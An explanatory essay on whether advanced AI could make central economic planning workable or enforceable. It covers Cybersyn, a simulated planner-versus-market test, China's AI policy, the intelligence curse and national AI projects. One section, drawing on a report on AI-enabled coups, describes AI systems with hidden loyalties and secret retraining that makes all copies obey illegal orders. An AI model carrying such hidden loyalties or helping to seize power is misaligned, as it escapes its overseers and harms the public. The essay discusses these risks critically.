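Engineers visited the factories and chose about five measures for each, such as energy use, raw materials and the share of workers absent, which they treated as a sign of unrest. Each firm sent its figures once a day. By May 1973 the system was due to cover more than 100 enterprises, about 27 per cent of nationalised industry. If 100 enterprises each sent five figures, the computer would receive 500 a day. That was far too little information for a detailed plan, even in a country much smaller than the Soviet Union, which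 had 12 million products.

A program called Cyberstride looked for unusual changes in the figures. Suppose a mill that normally used ten tonnes of cotton a day reported only six. Beer intended the mill's manager to receive the first warning and have a fixed time to solve the problem. If he failed, the program's operators would then tell the textile committee, and after that more senior officials. Beer hoped this would leave factories as much freedom as possible.

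The staff did not follow Stafford Beer's design. Shalizi's *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes on Medina's book, reports that they alerted the factory, the agency's telex room and a project director at the same time. They could easily drop the rule that protected the factories' freedom because nothing in the technology enforced it.

Cybersyn's two other parts were a computer model of the economy for testing policies, which never got past the experimental stage, and a futuristic control room with seven chairs and a ring of screens. Photographs of the room are a large part of why Cybersyn is famous, but the room never came into operation. The screens weren't connected to a computer, and graphic designers drew the charts for them by hand.

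### The truckers' strike

In October 1972, truck owners who opposed Allende began a national strike that threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up an emergency centre that used the telex network to find out where fuel and raw materials were needed, which roads were open and where trucks were available. It handled about 2,000 messages a day. An official in charge of energy credited the network with coordinating 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 striking drivers.

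Shalizi is less impressed. The emergency centre seems not to have used Cyberstride or the control room, and he thinks telegrams would have worked as well. The network also didn't break the strike, which ended after Allende brought senior military officers into his cabinet. But Shalizi accepts that the network probably gave the government more time and a better bargaining position.

Coordinating the trucks was also much easier than planning an economy. The government had one urgent aim and a few hundred vehicles, and it didn't have to work out whether steel was worth more in a bridge or a tractor. The network helped the government stay in control during an emergency, but that is little evidence of how well it could meet people's wants in normal times. When truckers went on strike again in August 1973, the network could still show which roads were open, but it couldn't stop opponents from attacking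 the trucks that used them.

Cybersyn gave Chile's government more current information. Economic statistics had previously taken about six months to collect. Medina writes that after the first strike, the president received a daily report on production and transport, based on data only a few days old.

We don't know whether this improved production. Cyberstride produced its first results in March 1972, and the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, less than 18 months later. During that time Chile had soaring inflation, shortages, strikes and an American campaign to cut off its foreign credit, so any change in a factory's output could have had many causes. Researchers might have learned more by comparing factories in the network with similar ones outside it, but the coup came before the system was complete.

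A longer trial would mainly have tested whether monitoring helps managers. Cyberstride could alert managers that a mill was short of cotton, but people then had to find the cotton or decide which other mill should go without. Shalizi therefore thinks it is nonsense to call Cybersyn a decentralised planning system. He compares it to the dashboards companies now use to track performance, and says the software would run easily on anyone's phone. He points out that managers would have had reasons to falsify their figures if the system had become important.

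Critics in Chile called the project a form of surveillance. Beer worried about how other governments might use it, and warned that officials who adopted some of the tools without the rest of his design could turn them into "instruments of oppression". In 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa both invited him to build a similar system.

### A planner against two markets

A simulation avoids some of these difficulties because the researcher can give a planner and a market the same economy and crises. In June 2026 Fernández Salguero published a program that does this, along with a detailed criticism of his own results.

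Each simulated economy, or "world", has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. Some worlds are ordinary, and others have too little factory capacity, a surge in demand for certain goods or a fuel crisis. Problems such as cyberattacks, corruption and faulty data can also occur.

The planner receives estimates of demand that are typically about 3 per cent off. It uses the input–output equations to work out how much each sector has to produce. If there is enough capacity, it then raises the supply of essential goods to at least 94 per cent of demand.

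In the first market, the program assigns each firm to a sector at random. A firm produces more when the price is well above its costs, and prices rise when demand exceeds supply. This market runs for ten rounds. The second market, which Fernández Salguero calls a meta-market, has smoother price changes and a larger extra supply of every good.

A separate part of the program scores the outcomes on eleven measures, such as unmet demand, inequality, pollution, corruption and rights violations. It combines these scores into a single "loss", where lower is better, using 25 sets of weights because people disagree about what matters most.

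| Simulated worlds | Planner | Market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training worlds | 0.1018 | 0.3072 | 0.2679 |
| 5 worlds held back for testing | 0.1100 | 0.3127 | 0.2697 |
| 100 additional worlds | 0.1332 | 0.3326 | 0.2870 |

The planner had the lowest average loss in every world. In the fuel crisis, about 8 per cent of demand for essential goods went unmet under the planner, compared with 78 per cent in the market and 67 per cent in the meta-market. Fernández Salguero also had the program search for combinations of problems that would make the planner do worse than another system. It came closest in a world with too little capacity, where under one set of weights the planner's loss was 96 per cent of the meta-market's.

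### Why the planner won

In a representative world, 61 of the 150 sectors (40.7 per cent) had no firm at all. That is close to the 59 or so we should expect to be empty if 140 firms each pick a sector at random. In a real market, a shortage of soap would raise its price and attract soap makers. In the simulation, firms can't change sectors and no new ones can start, so its market lacks one of the main ways real markets deal with shortages. The planner sets a production target for every sector and never has to pay to build a factory in an empty one.

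Only the planner uses the production network, the table of what each sector needs from the others. The market's firms don't buy inputs, so a steel shortage doesn't stop them from making tractors. This makes production easier for them, but they also can't respond to one another's needs the way Hayek's tin users did.

The scoring has a related flaw. In the earlier example of steel and grain, the economy had to produce 22 tonnes of steel for households to receive 15. If output fell to 18 tonnes, industry would use 6.6 and households would get only 11.4. The program would compare the 18 tonnes with the 15 that households wanted and find no shortage. A planner that aims for 22 tonnes can therefore miss its target by up to 7 tonnes before the program records a shortage, while a market aiming for 15 has no such margin.

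The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero, so the planner never spies on anyone, seizes a workshop unfairly or punishes a manager without a hearing. This gives the planner a considerable advantage, because rights are one of the two measures that get extra weight. It also meant that the search for the planner's weaknesses could never find an abuse of power.

The simulation also leaves out most of Hayek's problem. The planner knows what inputs each sector needs and how much it can produce, and receives an approximate summary of each region's local information. Nobody invents anything, because innovation appears only as a penalty that grows under certain conditions. People don't gain by exaggerating their needs in the part of the program that tests this. But that test imposes heavy penalties for large exaggerations and includes an auditor Soviet planners didn't have, who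 can't be bribed or deceived and receives a fairly accurate signal of what each person needs.

Fernández Salguero concludes that the planner is better in the economy he programmed, but that this does not show planning would be better in a real one. All 44 of the program's automatic checks passed, but he acknowledges that he had simply set some of them to "true". The simulation is still useful because other researchers can run it, find these faults and correct them.

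### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, the planner and the firms would get steel from the same mills, wait for the same deliveries and face the same breakdowns. Firms could enter a sector by paying for a factory, and the planner would also have to pay for its factories and wait for them to be built. The program would count only the goods that reached people.

Each participant would know only what it could plausibly find out. A baker might know her own customers, while the planner would see her reports, her sales records and whatever its inspectors noticed. The baker could lie, and the inspectors could be wrong or corrupt. Rights violations would result from what the planner and firms did, such as how closely they watched people, instead of being fixed in advance.

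Fernández Salguero also wants researchers to test each rule separately. In his simulated fuel crisis, the planner did well partly because it was told to supply essential goods first. A market economy can also have emergency reserves or rationing, so to tell whether the planning or the rule made the difference, a fair test would include a market with such a rule and a planner without one.

The simulation should also use data from at least one real country, and an independent team should design some of the crises after the programmers have finished both sides. He suggests starting with a past fuel crisis, giving the model only the data available beforehand, and checking whether it predicted the shortages and queues that followed. He expects that the planner would no longer win every time in a fairer test.

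To test advanced AI, researchers would have to give it to both the planner and the firms. They could then vary the planner's computing power relative to the firms' and include products whose appeal nobody could know until someone tried to sell them.

### An AI that sets taxes

The best-known earlier simulation with an AI policymaker was the AI Economist, which researchers at the software company Salesforce introduced in 2020. Simulated people gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses, while an AI learned by trial and error which income tax rates to set. Its rates improved a combined measure of equality and productivity by 16 per cent compared with a standard formula from tax theory. The simulated people also learned to reduce their taxes by alternating between high and low incomes.

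Its successors, LLM Economist and the proposal for "social digital twins", replace these simple agents with language models, so their forecasts may be more realistic.

But none of these systems tests central planning. In the AI Economist, people decided what to gather, build and trade, and the AI only taxed their income. Researchers also chose the goal, so a high score does not mean citizens would have agreed with its balance between equality and output. A finance ministry could use such a system to compare tax proposals in an ordinary market economy.

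### China's plans and Jack Ma's forecast

No government appears to be planning a whole economy with AI. China might seem the most likely to do so, since it has five-year plans, many state-owned companies and advanced AI. In his 2016 forecast about data and the invisible hand, Jack Ma said the planned economy would grow over the next thirty years.

In the 1950s, China's five-year plans set output targets for state factories. The plan for 2026 to 2030 instead sets national priorities, such as reducing dependence on foreign technology. Ministries and local governments pursue these with subsidies, loans, state purchasing and permits. The government still controls some prices and owns many of the largest companies, but most firms choose their own products and suppliers and sell at market prices.

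China's AI policy follows the same pattern. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The government is pushing companies to use AI, but it is not using AI to decide what they should make.

China has also treated data as a factor of production, like land or labour, and set up a National Data Administration in 2023. A central planner would want all this data in one place. Chinese officials collect a great deal of it, but the government is also trying to create a market for data by encouraging exchanges where companies can buy and sell it.

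This is industrial policy, not central planning, because no single authority decides what the whole economy produces. Ten years into Ma's thirty-year forecast, China has far more data and much better AI than when he made it, but it still relies on markets for most goods.

The Chinese state does have a lot of control over the companies that hold the data. In November 2020, shortly after Ma publicly criticised financial regulators, they stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. They then made it restructure its business, but did not start deciding which goods people could buy with its app.

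## Could control of advanced AI give someone the power to impose a plan?

When Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's share offering in 2020, the company obeyed. A government that wanted to plan a whole economy would need the same obedience from every farm, factory and shop. Past rulers needed millions of people to help them get it. Managers had to carry out the plan, workers had to turn up, and soldiers and police had to deal with those who refused. Any of these groups could cause serious disruption by refusing to cooperate, as Chile's truck owners did when they went on strike in 1972.

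Advanced AI could do much of this work instead. If Chile's trucks had driven themselves using software the government controlled, the government could have kept them moving through the strike. Whoever controls such AI might be able to enforce an economic plan, even a bad one, without most people's help.

### Companies whose workers all agree

Large organisations have many extra costs because their members want different things. A manager hides spare capacity, a department argues for a bigger budget, and head office pays auditors to check on both. These costs grow faster than the number of staff, which helps to explain why companies stop growing. The cryptographer Wei Dai argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that AI could remove almost all of them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means much the same as advanced AI.) If every worker were a copy of one AI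 whose only goals were the chief executive's, the copies could trust the information they gave each other.

Dai also expects monopolies in different industries to gain by merging. Suppose one company mills all the flour and another bakes all the bread. The flour for a loaf costs 20p to mill, and baking adds no further cost. At a price of P pence, people buy (100 − P) thousand loaves a day. If the companies are separate, the mill earns most by charging 60p for the flour, and the bakery then earns most by charging 80p a loaf, at which price people buy 20,000 loaves. A merged company would count the flour at its true cost of 20p, charge 60p a loaf and sell 40,000. Its profit would be £16,000 a day, compared with a total of £12,000 for the two separately. Customers would also be better off, though competition would help them far more, by bringing the price down to 20p.

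If such mergers kept bringing gains, one owner could end up owning everything. Dai saw no reason, on grounds of efficiency alone, why one AI shouldn't control the whole economy. He thought some countries might therefore nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. Other countries would then have to do the same or fall behind.

All this assumes developers can make AI workers share their owner's aims. If the workers had aims of their own, the owner would face the old costs again.

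In the comments on Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that even perfectly loyal workers may not understand their company's plan. He had shared the goals of the large companies where he had worked, but their plans were too big and complicated for him to understand. Copies of an AI in different places would also have to keep one another informed. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions as separate businesses, each with its own accounts, and coordinate them only when that brought a clear gain. Shah pointed out that if each division became a monopoly, the company would have no alternative supplier when a division was inefficient.

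Shah came to agree that conflicting aims harm companies more than poor communication does. He expected competition law to keep stopping companies from becoming too powerful, so he worried more about a government that its people could no longer control. Dai thought international rivalry would weaken such laws. He recalled that many people in the West had favoured central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake theirs, but he admitted that this also showed the risk of predicting the future from theory.

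The Soviet example also shows how the pressure on other countries could reverse. If a country put its whole economy under one AI and performed badly because it had lost market prices or independent inventors, its rivals would have no reason to copy it. AI workers with a single aim would make very large organisations easier to run, but Dai's prediction about whole countries would hold only if AI also solved the other problems of planning.

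### Rulers who don't need taxpayers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives two practical reasons for governments and companies to look after ordinary people: people earn money for those in power, through taxes and profits, and they can threaten that power by voting or rebelling. A government that relies on income tax gains by building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. If AI did nearly all the work, most of the revenue would come from AI companies and their customers, and the government would no longer get a return on its schools.

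The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet almost three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs human soldiers and civil servants.

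They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country, while oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. They will take it as a sign that the curse has begun if taxes on AI companies grow to a similar share.

The curse could also reduce the revenue a ruler loses from a bad economic plan. Suppose a plan reduces what people earn by a third. A government that gets all its revenue from taxing those earnings loses a third of it. A government that gets 90 per cent of its revenue from AI data centres, and the rest from taxing earnings, loses only about 3 per cent, so it can carry on with the plan for much longer.

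But money isn't the only influence on how rulers behave. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute much of the difference to whether rulers feared a revolt. Norway did better than either country. Its oil fund holds over $300,000 per citizen, and it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found the oil.

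Retired people are another problem for the theory. Most receive more from the state than they pay in, yet democratic governments compete for their votes. If AI put everyone in the same position as retired people, voters might choose generous pensions for all.

Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse, but think few countries have institutions as good as Norway's. They also doubt that fear of revolt would protect people under an autocrat with advanced AI, because the autocrat could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. Pensioners' votes count because officials and soldiers accept the results of elections, so the theory depends on whether a ruler could do without officials and soldiers too.

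### Enforcement without willing officials

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check on power by letting a leader replace people who might refuse orders with systems that obey only him. It also considers AI systems secretly loyal to someone other than their official owner, and small groups with sole access to AI far more capable than anyone else's.

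An economic plan needs less dramatic forms of cooperation, such as inspecting businesses. If a country has five million businesses and each inspector can watch twenty, the government needs 250,000 inspectors. Any of them might take a bribe, warn a friend or help to cover up false reports, as some Soviet party officials did. AI inspectors would have no friends to protect and would cost little to copy. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in a comment on Dai's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom writes that an AI organisation would also have no disgruntled employees for its rivals to bribe.

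A government could not completely replace soldiers and police without robots, and in late 2026 people still do most of this work. But it could enforce much of a plan remotely. If a baker ignored her quota, a program could freeze her bank account and cancel her flour deliveries the same day.

The argument also assumes that AI would carry out illegal orders, but developers can train it to refuse. Refusal by AI might be more effective than refusal by soldiers, because a leader can replace a reluctant general with a willing one, whereas every copy of the AI would refuse. However, anyone who could secretly retrain the system could make all the copies comply. Forethought therefore recommends that developers check their models for hidden loyalties and that no single person control the most capable systems.

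### Control of what people know

A planner would find it easier to stay in power if people didn't know how badly the plan was going. If the shops in Leeds have no bread, people may blame a local bakery until they hear that the shops in Hull and York have none either.

In his 2023 essay, which Diplomatic Courier republished, Acemoglu warned that AI might concentrate information even in a market economy. Google and Microsoft were leading its development, and he could easily imagine a large share of humanity getting its information from one model. He thought control of data was already keeping competitors out, and that companies that depended on keeping people online were spreading outrage and extremism, though he did not equate Google and Microsoft with the Chinese Communist Party. He thought keeping information decentralised, as Hayek wanted, might now require more regulation.

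Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic concentration could turn into political power. Large companies can spend more on lobbying, and American policy already seems to follow the wishes of economic elites and organised interests more closely than those of average citizens. Companies whose AI searches, summarises and selects the news can also influence what the public discusses. Educated populations tend to have more stable democracies, so if AI gave people less reason to study, they might gradually become less able to hold their leaders to account.

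These dangers depend on most people relying on a few models whose owners can slant the answers without anyone noticing. Someone who doubts one chatbot can ask another, and journalists can put the same question to all of them, but this helps only if the same person doesn't control the chatbots being compared. Competition has changed since Acemoglu wrote. Anthropic, which he did not mention, had the highest-scoring public model in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the political effects will depend less on centralisation than on whether those with power are accountable.

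### How widely is AI spreading?

Drago and Laine use the shift from bronze to iron weapons to show why it matters who can obtain a technology. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could fight with bronze weapons, which let them dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies of foot soldiers, and power became more widely spread.

Goldfarb expects AI to be more like iron. By 2000, over 90 per cent of large American workplaces used the internet for basic services. AI has spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and by late 2024, 40 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI. Goldfarb notes that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give no specific reason why advanced AI should spread less widely. He adds that several companies must keep competing and regulators must allow developers to publish open models.

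Those figures count AI users, who don't necessarily control the AI they use. A baker who subscribes to an AI service depends on a company that can raise the price, change how the model behaves or close her account. Open-weight models give her more independence. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy that nobody else can switch off.

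The best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they took to match the scores of earlier closed models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the gap shrank from six to ten months for most of 2025 to four to seven months by July 2026.

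The gap may now be growing again. Tom's Hardware reported in November that it could reach nine months, partly because the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. American companies had also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If open-weight developers depend on distillation, the leading companies can slow their competitors by preventing it.

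These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text, one measure of their ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model. The public may therefore be further behind the leading companies than these comparisons suggest.

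A lag of a few months matters more when AI improves faster. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a September report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla estimated that the length of the tasks closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and that open models were 4.4 months behind. The closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long:

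2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.7

If AI sped up its own development until this length doubled every month, the same lag would give the closed models a 21-fold advantage:

2^4.4 ≈ 21

Few people could run the best open models on their own hardware. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the leading Chinese model, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on a widely used index. Most customers therefore rent open models from companies with data centres. These companies can refuse to serve a customer, but the customer can usually switch to a competitor that runs the same model.

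Ownership of computing power is also concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined about 500 large systems. The United States had around three-quarters of their total performance and China about 15 per cent. Companies owned about 80 per cent, up from 40 per cent in 2019. The study covered only a minority of the world's AI computing, and companies have built much more since. Open models don't remove the advantage of owning more computing power, because an owner with nine times as many chips can run nine times as many AI workers on the same model. A planner tracking everyone else's AI would therefore need a large share of the total computing power.

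In late 2026, no one company or government has all the most capable AI. But a few companies own most of the computers that run it, and they are concentrated in one country. This division of control might be enough to prevent a single ruler, but it might not protect ordinary people from the intelligence curse. If five companies did all the work in an economy, they might compete fiercely and still not need anyone else's labour.

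### Companies and states

A company that dominated AI could plan everything it owned, but even very large economic power would not necessarily let it impose a plan on people who refused to deal with it. It could buy bakeries, run them with AI and undercut the rest. But it could not order a baker with loyal customers and her own oven to close. A state could, because it has police and courts, and it can also tax people who never buy anything from it.

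The company might still acquire that power. If she needed its AI to take payments, order flour and file her tax return, it could drive her out of business by withdrawing the service. It could also gain influence over a government that relied on its AI to run the tax office and the army. In the extreme case that Forethought considers, the company's leaders could use AI to seize the state.

A government could also take control of the companies. Competition between AI companies limits what each of them can do, but it offers less protection against a government with authority over all of them. The United States can already decide which foreign customers may have advanced chips. By November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese developer Zhipu was delaying new models because it lacked computing power, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had idle chips.

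A government could therefore turn five competing companies in its country into a single state project by passing a law, if the companies obeyed it. To judge how widely power over AI is spread, we need to count the governments that could take control of it as well as the companies that own it.

### A single national AI project

Some people want a government to combine AI development into one project. In 2024, the top recommendation of a commission that advises the US Congress on China was to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

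The case for a single government project is mainly about safety and national security. Aschenbrenner thought private laboratories protected their secrets so badly that China could steal their models. A government could guard one site as closely as it guards nuclear weapons. A single project would also have no domestic competitors, so with a clear lead over other countries it could take three more months to test a model that might be dangerous. If one of five competing companies did the same, it may lose its customers to the other four. Aschenbrenner also preferred elected leaders, restrained by courts and a legislature, to a chief executive who answered only to a board.

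Critics reply that the project would still be racing against other countries and might make them hurry. They also argue that although a single site is easier to guard, a spy or a reckless director there could do more damage. PauseAI, a group that wants international control over the training of AI models, admits that centralisation might make a takeover more likely by creating "a single point of failure". *The Intelligence Curse* quotes this admission and complains that the group offers no remedy.

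Drago and Laine worry most about who would control production. The Manhattan Project gave the American government control of atomic bombs, but not of ordinary businesses such as bakeries. AI that could do most people's work would help make almost everything, so an authority with sole control of that AI would also control production. In a footnote, they call this "akin to central planning".

Whether it became central planning would depend on how the project distributed its AI. If it sold AI services to everyone at the same published price, as a national electricity company sells power, the baker could still decide what to bake and compete with her neighbours. If officials decided which businesses could have AI, and for what, they would be planning the economy even if every business remained privately owned. A law could require the first arrangement, but the government might be tempted to ration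 AI in an emergency. If it later changed the law, nobody outside the project would have comparable AI with which to resist.

Drago and Laine would rather make society less vulnerable to dangerous AI, so that governments have less reason to centralise it. They want programmes on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines, to develop better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. For example, companies that make DNA would screen every order for dangerous sequences. These defences would have to be ready in time. Goldfarb argues for dispersal but lists cyberattacks and advanced weapons among its risks. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, nobody can recall every copy. Drago and Laine expect governments would centralise AI after a major disaster caused with its help.

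Competing companies could also agree on safety rules without merging. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the laboratories have already committed to shared safety standards under an agreement called the White House Accords. OpenAI published its figures on text prediction in November partly to help set common limits. Such agreements would reduce the pressure to skip tests while leaving customers a choice of supplier. But any company that thought it could win the race would have a reason to break them. Any harm from a national project would be harder to reverse than harm from a failed agreement, which is a good reason to try agreements first.

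### What a plan is for

Someone with enough power could make everyone follow a terrible plan. In 1932 and 1933, a famine killed millions of people in Soviet Ukraine. Acemoglu argues that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible from the region, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation. Better computers would have helped him find more grain.

Acemoglu uses this example to argue that concentrated power would be a major concern even if AI could do all the calculations that markets do. The example also shows that how well a plan performs depends on whose wants it serves. If a ruler wants only steel for tanks, an AI planner might deliver it very efficiently while the shops stay empty. A person who controlled AI could choose the plan's goals for everybody without having any reason to choose what other people wanted.

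A ruler with good intentions could still plan badly. Having power doesn't help the ruler learn whether people would like a product that nobody has made, and it can make people less willing to say that they dislike the products they get. If workers can't strike and critics can't publish, the ruler also loses some of the clearest warnings that a plan is failing. An AI adviser could give those warnings, as long as the ruler wanted to hear them and had not trained it to be agreeable.

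The ruler might also decide not to plan. China's government relies on markets for most goods because they have made the country richer. A ruler with advanced AI could do the same and tax the proceeds.

But AI could make it easier to persist with a failed plan. During the Russian civil war, the Bolsheviks seized grain from the peasants and banned most private trade. By early 1921 food production had collapsed, peasants were in revolt and sailors at the Kronstadt naval base had mutinied. Lenin crushed the mutiny, but he let the peasants sell their surplus grain again because the government needed them to feed the cities. If he had had machines to farm the land and put down the revolts, he could have kept the ban on private trade.

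## How does a plan that people choose differ from one forced on them?

The peasants whose revolts made Lenin stop seizing grain had never agreed to his plan. A farmer who pays an AI service to decide what she sows also follows somebody else's plan, but she signed up for it and can cancel. Econlib's *Socialist Fantasies* argues that the calculation debate should now focus on the moral question of whether planning an economy by computer, if it were possible, would liberate people or enslave them. That depends a good deal on whether people can refuse the plan.

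### What counts as coercion

Coercion in the narrow sense means making people comply by force or the threat of it. A government coerces a baker if it jails her for charging more than the fixed price. People or firms adopt a plan voluntarily if they hand their decisions to a system and could bear the consequences of leaving it. Most of the disagreement is about which consequences are bearable.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek wrote that someone coerces you by controlling your circumstances so closely that, to avoid something worse, you have to serve his ends instead of following your own plan. In his view, a famous painter who charges more than you can afford does not coerce you. Neither does the only employer who will hire you, even if you accept his low wage because your family would otherwise starve. But Hayek thought that a monopolist of something people cannot live without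 can coerce them. If every other spring in an oasis dries up, the owner of the last one can make the settlers do whatever he likes.

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, argued in 1923 that economic dependence is often coercive. A hungry man cannot take a loaf from a shop, because the police will stop him. To get the money for it, he has to work on terms that a property owner will accept. Hale concluded that the law backs an employer's threat to withhold wages. He did not think all coercion was wrong, and he noted that workers also coerce employers when they threaten to withhold their labour.

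These accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about a planned economy. In *Max*, Parson imagines an economy in which an AI directs production and machines have taken over many jobs, so society has to support people who don't work. Employers could no longer rely on the threat of destitution and would have to make jobs attractive enough that people chose them. By Hale's standard, there would be less coercion.

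But people would then depend on whoever paid their income. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek quotes Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". A state that was the only source of income would have the same power over people without jobs. A guaranteed income makes people freer only if officials cannot withhold it from their critics.

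### Agreeing on what to produce

Hayek also argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a full plan needs more agreement than a free people has. A planner who decides how much of everything to make has to rank nearly all of people's wants against one another. Voters might agree that there should be a plan without agreeing on what it should achieve. Hayek compared them to people who commit to a journey together before choosing a destination, and who may end up somewhere most of them don't want to go.

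A small example shows how bad this can get. Suppose a planner can afford one large programme, and three equal groups of voters rank the options differently:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Homes | Hospitals | Defence |
| B | Hospitals | Defence | Homes |
| C | Defence | Homes | Hospitals |

Suppose three groups of equal size, A, B and C, each rank homes, hospitals and defence. A and C prefer homes to hospitals, A and B prefer hospitals to defence, and B and C prefer defence to homes. Each option loses to another by two to one, so the planner has no majority view to carry out.

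Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If parliament first chooses between homes and hospitals, homes win and then lose to defence. An official who wants hospitals can instead have parliament choose between defence and homes first. Defence wins that vote and then loses to hospitals.

The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any method of combining people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking, without cycles, must break at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person always gets their way.

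In a market economy, people have to agree on fewer spending decisions. Voters still have to settle the defence budget and much of the health budget together, but people who want larger homes can spend their own money on them, and people who want private treatment can pay for it, without either group having to persuade the other. Hayek expected that a parliament trying to agree on a full economic plan would fail and leave the choices to experts. An AI could now replace those experts.

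### Can AI settle the conflict?

Zvi Mowshowitz, whom the Cosmos Institute quotes, thinks one AI could hold what a great many people, perhaps everyone, know and want, which no person or committee could do. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) proposes something similar for politics. Citizens have detailed views on many issues, but in an election they can only choose between a few parties. An AI could represent each citizen's views in full.

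This would not by itself end the cycle, because in the example we already know every voter's complete ranking and still no option wins. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes election results and prices as incomplete but useful summaries of what people know and want. In this example, even a complete summary would not end the cycle.

Knowing more about what people want might still help. An AI could find a plan nobody had thought of, such as a hospital with flats above it, which groups A and B might both prefer to defence. It could also estimate how strongly people feel about each option. Suppose each group scores the options out of ten. A gives homes 10, hospitals 6 and defence 0. B gives hospitals 10, defence 2 and homes 0. C gives defence 10, homes 9 and hospitals 0. Homes win with 19 points, ahead of hospitals with 16 and defence with 12.

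But this assumes that a point means the same for everyone. If members of B are ill and hospitals matter twice as much to them as their scores suggest, we might double B's scores. Hospitals would then win with 26 points. Even if we could compare people's feelings with brain scans, somebody would have to decide whether those with stronger feelings should get more. People who knew how the system worked would also have a reason to exaggerate, as factory managers do. So AI could describe the conflict more precisely and sometimes reduce it, but people would have to settle the rest.

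*Max* suggests how people might choose a plan. The AI would estimate each person's welfare and add up the results, and a legislature or a jury of randomly chosen citizens would set four numbers: how much inequality matters, how much the future matters compared with the present, how much risk to accept, and how to weigh consumption against things like a clean environment. Four numbers are few enough for voters to debate, and they are hard to rig in favour of one company.

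Voters could still disagree about the numbers in a cycle, as they did about homes and hospitals. They might also agree on all four numbers and be appalled by the resulting plan. Parson worries most about people who could quietly alter the AI's goal between the vote and the final calculation. Even a slight change could make them richer than the founders of technology companies, and the AI's apparent neutrality might hide what they had done.

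A fair vote does not make a plan voluntary for the people who voted against it. If 60 per cent of voters choose a plan that closes private bakeries, a baker who voted against it still has to close hers. The plan has a legitimacy that Lenin's lacked, and voters can repeal it at the next election, but the baker cannot opt out on her own.

### What people reveal by leaving

Suppose 1,000 bakers subscribe to an AI service that plans their baking. It sends too little rye flour to the north, and 300 northern bakers cancel. The company learns from the cancellations where its plan is failing, and losing the fees gives it a reason to care. It can also compare its subscribers' earnings with those of bakers who never joined. A ministry that commanded every baker would get no cancellations and would have no bakers outside the plan for comparison.

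A plan's mistakes also do less damage when people can refuse to join. If a plan wastes 20 per cent of what its members produce, and they make up 10 per cent of the economy, the country loses 2 per cent of its output, and the loss shrinks as members leave. If the government imposes the same plan on everyone, the country loses 20 per cent.

These benefits depend on the planner losing something when people leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nigeria's state railway kept giving poor service even though its customers could send their goods by lorry. The railway could rely on public money, so it did not need to win back the customers who left. Their departure may even have made the service worse, because they were the ones who would have complained loudest.

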